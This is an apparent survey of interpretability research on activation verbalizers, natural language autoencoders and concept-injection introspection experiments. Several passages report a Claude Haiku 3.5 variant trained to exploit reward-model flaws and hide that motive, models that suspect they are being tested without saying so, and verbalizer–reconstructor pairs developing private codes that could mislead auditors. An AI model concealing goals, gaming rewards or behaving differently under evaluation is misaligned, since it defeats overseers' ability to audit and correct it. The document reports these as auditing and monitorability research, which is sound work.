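In the attribute tasks, the studied model and the verbalizer have learned the same facts, so it is impossible to separate their contributions. Li and colleagues therefore invented people and gave each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They wrote biographies and interviews about these people and fine-tuned the studied model, but not the verbalizer, on these texts.

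The PersonaQA dataset has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit common associations with the name. In the shuffled version, the attributes are reassigned at random, and in the fantasy version, both the people and the attributes are invented. With Llama, the trained verbalizer named the correct country for 72% of people in the original version, although it had never learned about them. It did so for 3% in the shuffled version and 0% in the fantasy version.

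The original score therefore depended largely on associations between names and countries. When the verbalizer read activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. Across all six attributes, it scored at most 8% on the shuffled data. The untrained Patchscope reached 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but Li and colleagues suspect that it benefited from having many attempts at questions with few plausible answers.

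Both methods scored zero on every fantasy attribute. The test is severe because the verbalizer has to produce invented words it has never seen. The activations may also lack the answer, since the studied model may retrieve a person's favourite food only when asked about it, not while processing the name. A score of zero could result from either of these causes or from a verbalizer that ignores information the activations do contain.

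Li and colleagues next made a larger fantasy set, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained both models on the facts. The trained verbalizer now scored between 15% and 33%, and the Patchscope between 18% and 47%. A linear probe scored between 18% and 38%, so the activations seemed to contain only limited information about the attributes.

In the most revealing control, only the verbalizer had learned the facts. If it were reporting what the studied model had learned, its accuracy should have fallen to zero or to the level of guessing. The trained verbalizer averaged about 27%, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. The Patchscope averaged 37%, compared with 35%. With so few possible answers, guessing probably accounts for part of these scores. But accuracy did not fall, which is strong evidence that the verbalizer was mostly recognising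 names and supplying facts from its own training.

*Activation Oracles* reports partial success on a similar test. The researchers built their own shuffled set of 100 people and used oracles that had not learned the facts. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many attribute values applied to only three to five people, so always giving the same answer would typically score about 3% to 5%. The oracles so seem to have recovered some facts that only the studied model had learned.

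The low scores may partly reflect how the studied models had learned these facts. The models answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. The two studies suggest that verbalizers can sometimes report knowledge they lack themselves, but not reliably enough for a researcher to assume they have done so in a particular case.

### Models that explain their own features

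*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* takes its training answers from experiments on the studied model. For an SAE feature, the answer describes the texts that activate it. The researchers trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on features not used in training. A language model scored how well each description matched the feature's existing label. Complete activations have no such labels, so the researchers scored those descriptions by how well they predicted where the vector's direction would be active.

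| Verbalizer | Match with feature labels | Prediction score for complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting projection | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
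| Untrained SelfIE, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, because a model trained on its own features explains them better than an unrelated model does. Llama-3.1-8B also learned faster than Qwen3-8B. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on the feature labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama-3.1-8B's.

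However, the closely related Llama-3-8B did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B. A vector may mean much the same thing in two closely related models, so the advantage seems to depend on being similar to the model under study, not on being that model. Llama-3.1-70B needed a projection to convert the smaller model's vectors into its own space. Training this projection in advance to align the two models' activations raised the 70B model's match with the labels from 63.9 to 74.1, so much of its initial disadvantage came from converting the vectors poorly.

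In another of the study's tasks, a model had to predict how replacing an activation would change an answer, for example when a vector from a sentence about Rome replaces one in a sentence about Paris. After training, Qwen3-8B gave a completely correct prediction about itself in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without training.

In the other task, the studied model answered a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the verbalizer predicted how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B was correct about itself in 83.4% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B was correct about Qwen in 58.1%. This task doesn't require translating a vector, but Qwen may succeed by working out how it would answer without the hint. That would require the same knowledge and habits as the studied model, but no record of the earlier computation.

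### Whether the findings conflict

The studies use "privileged" in different senses. Li and colleagues test whether a reading contains information that the input text does not provide, while *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model explains itself more accurately than another model can. A verbalizer could interpret the circle vector better because it shares the studied model's vector space, but still recognise the word and supply the definition from its own memory.

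When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered 0% of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79% for Llama reading its own activations. Ministral answered 85% of the same questions correctly from the text, so it apparently could not read even the country's name from Llama's activations. This agrees with the finding that a verbalizer needs activations similar to its own.

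The feature descriptions also avoid some of Li and colleagues' objections. An SAE feature doesn't come from a particular sentence, so there is no source prompt to reconstruct, and the correct description depends on what activates that direction in the studied model. A verbalizer could not match directions to concepts using general facts alone.

The studies are compatible because better self-explanation does not prove that the explanation reports the model's own knowledge. When the verbalizer and the studied model have the same or nearly the same weights, the studied model probably knows any fact the verbalizer supplies. The explanation will often be right about the studied model's general knowledge even if that model did not use the fact while processing the source prompt. Self-explanation therefore makes it harder to tell whether the circle vector stored a definition or the verbalizer added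 one after the injection.

### Reconstructing the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. In its method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without seeing a question, and a second model answers questions using only that reconstruction. If a researcher applied AVPO to the circle vector and the reconstruction was "she drew a circle", a definition of a circle in the final answer would clearly have come from the second model.

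The reconstruction model first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then generates eight candidate reconstructions for each activation, and training makes it prefer candidates with higher scores:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

G measures whether the second model can answer a question about the main idea from the reconstruction, and D does the same for a specific detail. A measures the overlap of names and numbers with the source. This preference training can run for several rounds.

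The overall scores below are percentages that average the results for main ideas and details. UAV, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also uses a learned adapter to connect the activation to the verbalizer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B activations | Mistral-Small-24B activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 42.3 | 49.6 |
| LatentQA | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| UAV | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, before preference training | 38.9 | 41.1 |
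| AVPO with Qwen3-4B, after preference training | 62.4 | 63.8 |

AVPO beat the best other method by up to 17.1 points on main ideas and 9.3 on details. Training only on the preferred reconstructions brought almost no improvement, so the comparison between good and bad candidates mattered. Qwen3-4B's success suggests that a verbalizer from another model family can work well if an adapter learns to translate the activations.

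The size of the gain is uncertain, because Qwen3-32B judged both the candidates during training and the answers in this test. AVPO may have raised Qwen3-32B's scores partly in ways that do not make the text more accurate. Preference training also seems to have made the output more repetitive, as 36.6% of Qwen3-4B's reconstructions from Llama activations consisted largely of repeated phrases afterward, up from 1.5%.

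In another test, on 250 short patient summaries, fixed rules checked names, ages and sexes, and GPT-4.1-mini judged only the main complaint and one key finding. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the other trained verbalizers. It gave the correct name in 3% of cases, and the others did so in 1% to 9%. Before preference training, the reconstruction model invented names in only 6% of cases, so AVPO's low rate probably comes from separating reconstruction from answering. Preference training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering with no information about the patient.

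Zhao and colleagues say that both Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding the vector from its description, can produce incomplete or hallucinated text. AVPO makes such errors easier to find, but its reconstruction model can also fill gaps with likely words. AVPO is designed to recover the source text, so a high score is weak evidence of what the studied model concluded from it.

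### A proposed test with a made-up word

A proposed test would use a made-up word so that the verbalizer couldn't give a definition it had already learned. The source prompt would be "A blick is the set of points in a plane equally far from two fixed points. On the board she drew a blick." The researcher would copy the activation at the last token of the second "blick" and ask the verbalizer what the word means.

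If the verbalizer's output includes equal distance from two fixed points, that meaning cannot have come from the word "blick" alone. The first "blick" in the prompt serves as a control. The studied model processes it before the definition, so its activation should not lead to the same answer. If the researcher changes the definition to that of an ellipse, points whose distances from two fixed points add up to a constant, the decoded definition should also change.

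Success on these tests would be good evidence that the second activation carries information from the definition, but the activation may still contain only a partial copy of the prompt's words. Asking for something the prompt does not state, such as the shape of a blick, would not rule this out, because a verbalizer could recover the definition and work out the correct answer (a straight line) itself.

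Li and colleagues suggest using cases in which the studied model and the verbalizer respond differently to the same input. The researcher could fine-tune the studied model to believe, wrongly, that points equally far from two fixed points form a spiral, and leave the verbalizer unchanged. A spiral is a better choice than a circle because even random vectors can lead to definitions of round things. The possible explanations then predict different answers:

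| What the activation conveys | Answer after the definition changes | Shape of a blick, read from the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the word "blick" | a guess unrelated to the change | a guess |
| The text of the definition | the new definition | a straight line |
| The studied model's conclusion about shape | a shape that fits the new definition | a spiral |

If the verbalizer outputs "a spiral", that would be evidence of privileged information, since neither the prompt nor the verbalizer's training links a blick with a spiral. The researcher would also have to decode activations for unrelated words, such as "lamp", from the altered model, because fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave traces in many activations. If the verbalizer outputs "a spiral" for those words too, the result shows nothing specific about "blick".

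If the verbalizer answered "a straight line", that would suggest it had recovered the definition and reasoned from it. The answer would not prove that the altered model lacked the false belief, because the altered model might not work out the shape until a prompt asks for it. The researcher could train a probe on activations at other made-up words to check whether the false conclusion is already present at that point.

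## Checking a description by rebuilding the vector from it

The "blick" test depends on an answer that the researcher has planted. Most activations have no known answer, so a description can only be compared with the vector itself. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this by rebuilding the vector from the description. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. The text scores well if the new vector is close to the original. For example, the reconstructor might receive only the words "a round shape on a board" and have to rebuild the layer 15 activation at "circle".

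### The round trip and its score

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. They scale every activation to length 1 and train both models to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

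Here z is a text that the verbalizer V writes for the activation h, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from it. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average.

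In an invented example with two dimensions and four words, the activations are (1, 0) for "circle", (0, 1) for "square", (−1, 0) for "lamp" and (0, −1) for "table". Their average is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the FVE is 1 minus the average squared error. The errors in the table are assumed to be the same size for all four words.

| What the text conveys | Vector rebuilt for "circle" | Squared error | FVE |
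|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every word gets the same sentence | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Only "a shape" or "a household object" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The word, with some error | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first row helps test whether the prompt alone produces the definition. If it did, the reconstructor would receive similar text for every vector and could only return a fixed guess, which can't beat guessing the average vector. An FVE clearly above zero therefore rules out that explanation for the activations as a whole. But the second row shows that a text can recover half the variance without distinguishing a circle from a square.

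### Training on guesses, then on the score

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes three copies of one language model. The studied model stays frozen. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a placeholder's embedding and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the activation's source layer and reads the snippets inside a fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an offset then converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

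Plain copies did not work because the verbalizer had never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the lists. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

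Reinforcement learning then raised the score. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to the smallest errors, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. After training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

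The loss does not require readable text. Two models trained together could score well using a code in which "lamp" stands for roundness. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while FVE rose. As a further safeguard, the researchers penalise the verbalizer when its word probabilities move too far from those it had after the warm start.

### True themes and invented details

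Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewording explanations while keeping their meaning. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

They also used five tests where they could predict something the activation should contain. Performance improved with training, though sometimes only a little. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five. Like the attribute questions in the privileged-information experiments, these tests cannot show that an explanation contains more than the text reveals.

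To measure errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and checked each against the source. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA gave the correct subject but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. In the rhyme example below, it quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training.

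The reconstructor provides some help in spotting false claims. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often true, so the researchers advise reading explanations for recurring themes. Both findings come from claims about the source text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was planning can't be checked against that text, and their error rate could be different.

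### Use in audits of Claude

Several case studies test explanations against other evidence. In one, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "habit" became "house", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the studied model's activation:

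$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z)$$

When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". This links the explanation to something that affects the output, though it worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. But the edit put the word "mouse" into the text, so the added vector may just have promoted that word.

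A second edit avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the two versions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit named no number, so it must have acted on something closer to how the model treated the reward. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

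In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later confirmed this by finding training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies.

#### The auditing game

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal this. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

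The NLA in this game started from the altered model, so its verbalizer already had the hidden knowledge in its weights. When it described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias, it may have drawn the habit from the activation and the explanation from those weights. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but more to someone who wants to know whether the activation at that token represented the motive. The descriptions also varied by layer. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations contributed something.

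#### Suspicion of being tested

One audit result concerns models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the explanations referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions met this criterion, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. Steering the model towards awareness raised it, and steering away lowered it.

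These comparisons are good evidence that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all of these changes in the same way.

### Whether the warm start shapes the explanations

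The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude guesses a model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* altered the guesses and then trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code.

The researchers first added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of 780 training iterations. Next, they had Claude include a love of Carthage in the guesses themselves. After 100 iterations, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city, and after 200 only 0.6% did. Explanations have a length limit, so words that don't help describe the particular activation take up room for more useful ones.

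In the third experiment, Claude wrote guesses that were related to each text but false. After the NLA was trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged its claims on 1,000 new texts.

| Guesses in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

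The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were false. This is strong evidence that a high score does not require true explanations and that much of their accuracy comes from the warm start. It also shows that the reconstructor can learn from false statements, provided they vary with the text in a regular way. For example, a false claim about a library catalogue still indicates a different kind of passage than a false claim about a baking recipe.

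A correct last token may account for much of the score, whatever the other paragraphs contain. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to invent things. Another NLA reached an FVE of 0.67 after a warm start that used only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last token.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the training set was a fifth the size of Anthropic's. The Qwen researchers report that in Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were true. The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either Qwen version, so ranking the models by FVE would have put the least accurate explanations above the most accurate ones.

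In the two studies, the share of true claims fell sharply during training for Qwen but stayed roughly level for the Claude models. Later results are closer to the Qwen finding. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training on reconstruction made explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They limited this increase by having explanations distinguish whole distributions of possible activations instead of predicting a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that every evaluation improved early in training, but that longer training could harm some auditing results. A rising FVE is therefore not a safe reason to keep training.

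### An independent version on Qwen3-8B

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related approach, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. "Cycle-consistent" refers to the same round trip from activation to text and back. Chalnev's method uses activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Training starts with about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby-token prediction, so it doesn't depend on guesses about a model's thoughts. This is followed by 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with cosine similarity as the score.

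Among 1,000 candidate activations, the one closest to the rebuilt vector was its source in 95.7% of cases. The descriptions were much less reliable as statements about the text. In the next test, GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions from a description of the last token's activation, and a linear probe answered the same questions from the activation itself.

| Property of the text | Linear probe | Description |
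|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past or other tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes had an advantage because each one was trained on a single property, while a description has to cover everything in at most 128 tokens. The result for language was poor because the verbalizer was trained only on English. A version with multilingual training reached 78.5%.

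Arithmetic shows more clearly that descriptions can leave out information the activation contains. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time. The descriptions contained the right first digit in 52% of cases and the full answer in none. They tended to mention common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12 whatever the problem was. For a story about Alice giving apples to Bob, the verbalizer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. The name and the object are wrong, but the description may still lead the reconstructor close to the right vector because it also has a girl giving away countable objects.

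### Identifying a vector and describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld based a general objection on this gap. A description can identify an activation by distinguishing it from others, or characterise it by stating what it does in the model's computation. They imagine an explanation that names apologetic words, such as "sorry", to which the state responds, and then claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to break bad news. The apologetic words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. If the claim about the model's choice is wrong, that affects the score only as much as the wrong words change the rebuilt vector.

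For the circle vector, a researcher could skip the verbalizer and give the reconstructor several hand-written texts. These similarities are invented:

| Text | Cosine similarity to the circle vector |
|---|---|
| "all points at the same distance from a centre" | 0.82 |
| "the shape of a wheel's rim" | 0.83 |
| "the shape of a wheel's rim, in a text that will turn to bicycles" | 0.82 |
| "four equal sides and four right angles" | 0.58 |

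The score would distinguish a circle from a square, but not the first text from the second. A reader who knows geometry would infer a circle from either text, even if the studied model had represented neither wheels nor distances while it processed "On the board she drew a circle". The third text adds a prediction that is probably false, which barely changes the score.

A defender of NLAs can reply that such claims sometimes matter, since changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the rebuilt vector far enough to alter the model's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that the score reflects only the vector's movement, and that the steering experiment is what showed what the state did. They also note that the deletion test covered only claims about the source text, so it gives no evidence about claims of purpose.

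#### Measurements of the difference

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures identification separately from discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a closely similar false one, on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing descriptions into vectors, and the test selected the description whose vector was closer to the real activation. It selected the verbalizer's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Another model then wrote alternatives that changed a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Against these, the test selected the original 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%.

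The angles explain why. The rebuilt vector typically missed the real activation by 22 degrees. Changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. For an exactly perpendicular move, the new error θ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for a false rival was also 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The score was therefore more sensitive to new wording than to a new falsehood.

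This test could make discrimination look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. In the warm-start experiments, however, fewer than 8% of the claims from an ordinary NLA for a Qwen model of the same size were true of the text. If "trademark" was false in the original description, even a good scoring method couldn't be expected to score it above "copyright".

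Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoids this assumption by asking only whether the score depends on a claim. For a claim c in the text z, the measure is

$$\Delta(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

where r is the reconstruction score, set to 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with c replaced by a false alternative. The explanations scored 0.84 overall, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. The true share may be higher, because the method also missed many cases in which the activation was known to encode a topic.

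A probe could recover specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as the general subject, so many details may be missing from the vector. If so, the reconstructor is working correctly when it ignores them, the verbalizer is introducing errors when it adds them, and readers are mistaken if they treat a high score as evidence for them.

Dingeto also built small artificial settings where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the two models developed a private code, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Larger NLAs show little sign of this. In Denamganaï's test, having an outside model rewrite a description typically moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% as far as replacing it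 with a description of another conversation would. About 5% of rewrites did much more damage for no visible reason, so it is still worth checking an important description with a second reconstructor.

The objection therefore holds for small factual details in the NLA that both researchers examined. Neither tested whether it holds for claims about what a model intends or what a state is for, which matter most in an audit.

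### Describing the difference between two activations

A description is easier to judge when the researcher knows what a vector should mean from the way it was made. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, made such vectors by arithmetic and gave them to the released verbalizers for four open models. From the activations for "king", "man" and "woman", for example, they would compute

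$$v = h_{\text{king}} - h_{\text{man}} + h_{\text{woman}}$$

and look for "queen" in the description. At the most informative position, the descriptions named the target word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The verbalizer might have responded to "woman" alone and produced a related word. To test this, the researchers kept only the analogies in which the third word's activation alone never led to the target. The combined vector still produced the target in 77% to 82% of cases. This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to the direction of the vector, including what the researcher subtracted. A geometric version could compute "sphere" minus "circle" plus "square" and look for "cube". If that worked, the vectors would have to carry something about the relation between flat and solid shapes, beyond a label for each word. It would still not show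 that the model uses this relation when it reads "circle".

The same researchers subtracted a model's activations from those of fine-tuned copies that each hid a secret word. Descriptions of the differences named the word for most of the copies, even at tokens before the user's message. As a control, the researchers compared each copy's descriptions with every other copy's secret word. "Book" appeared in the descriptions for nearly all the copies, so a correct "book" was weak evidence. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for new copies of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

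The NLAs did less well at detecting that a model had learned to give harmful advice. On a scale of 1 to 5, an agent that used their descriptions averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for Activation Oracles, 3.55 for a method that needs no training and 1.80 for an agent without access to activations. Many descriptions opened with a remark about genre and format, such as the tone of a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent treated the recurring remark as the main finding. Looking for repeated themes helps to filter out invented details, but it can also give too much weight to the verbalizer's habits.

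### What a good reconstruction establishes

The reconstructor receives only the text, so a good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation. If the rebuilt vector is closer to the circle vector than to those for "square", "sphere" and "wheel", the text also carries enough information to pick the circle vector out of that set. Picking out one activation is much easier among those from 1,000 unrelated passages than among those from 1,000 sentences about round things, and only success at the harder task would show that the description is precise.

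A high score does not show whether the circle vector encodes the defining property or only the word, because the reconstructor, like the verbalizer, can add knowledge. The reconstructor began as a copy of the studied model's lower layers, so when it reads "circle" it computes much of what the studied model computed there. If the circle vector includes a representation of equal distance, the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the word alone. If the vector encodes only the word, the reconstructor may infer the idea of a circle from the full definition and produce nearly the same vector. The word and the definition could therefore both score well in either case.

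Šekrst and Geld propose a way to find which parts of a description deserve more confidence. The researcher changes one clause and rebuilds the vector. If the vector hardly moves, the score gives that clause no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does move, the researcher can steer the studied model with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors and test whether the model's behavior changes to match the edit. For the text about a wheel's rim, the researcher would change "bicycles" to "coins", steer with the difference, and check whether the model becomes more likely to write about coins.

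## Asking the model to report what was injected

In an introspection experiment, researchers add a vector to a model's activations during a conversation and ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On other trials they inject nothing, so they can count false alarms, where the model reports a thought that wasn't injected. A verbalizer always receives a vector to describe, so "nothing" is never the right answer.

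### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey published this protocol as "concept injection" in the 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made concept vectors for 50 randomly chosen words, using each model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about {word}". A researcher would make the circle vector for this test the same way, rather than copying an activation from "On the board she drew a circle".

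The inspection prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lindsey added the vector at the layer it came from, starting just before the question and continuing to the end of the reply. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

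Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best settings, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's production models claimed to detect a thought. Base models, which had only learned to continue text, gave many false alarms and did no better with an injection than without one.

Most trials failed, and the kind of failure depended partly on injection strength. After weak injections, the model usually denied noticing anything. Very strong injections dominated the reply. For example, the vector for "dust" led to a remark about a faint speck of dust. With the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the vector had clearly influenced the reply even though the model did not report it.

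The vectors might also have made the model answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting them during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because doing so let it mention the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could name any concept when it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

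Tests on other models need the same controls. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment by Godet in which steering Mistral-22B moved its answers towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey requires an introspective report to meet four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
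- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would lead to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.
- Internality: the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that writes three sentences about circles and then reports a preoccupation with circles may have inferred this from its own words.
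- Metacognitive representation: the model internally represents the fact that it is in this state, and the report comes from that representation. A representation of "a thought about a circle" would qualify, while an impulse to write "circle" would not.

Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly. His indirect evidence comes from the model's answers to the yes-or-no question. A vector for "circle" has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so a model that answers "yes" only when a vector is present must have detected something about its state, though possibly only that the state was unusual.

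### Naming the concept without noticing it

The main confound is that the circle vector makes the word "circle" more likely. Suppose a researcher asks the model what it is thinking about while injecting the vector. The model begins "I am thinking about a" in response to the question, then writes "circle" because the vector raised that word's score. The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model need not have represented anything about its own state before writing that last word.

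If $w_{\text{circle}}$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for "circle", the direct effect of the injection on that word's score is roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}_{\text{circle}} = \alpha\, w_{\text{circle}} \cdot v$$

This leaves out rescaling and anything later layers do with the vector. If the score for "circle" rose by 4, for example, its odds would increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and a probability of 0.5% would become about 22%.

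Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, could name an injected concept separately from whether it could detect the injection. To test naming alone, they began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish the sentence. Naming improved as they moved the injection towards the late layers, whereas detection was best when they injected in the middle layers. They consider late-layer naming unsurprising, since adding a "bread" direction near the output can easily lead the model to write "bread".

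### Causal bypassing

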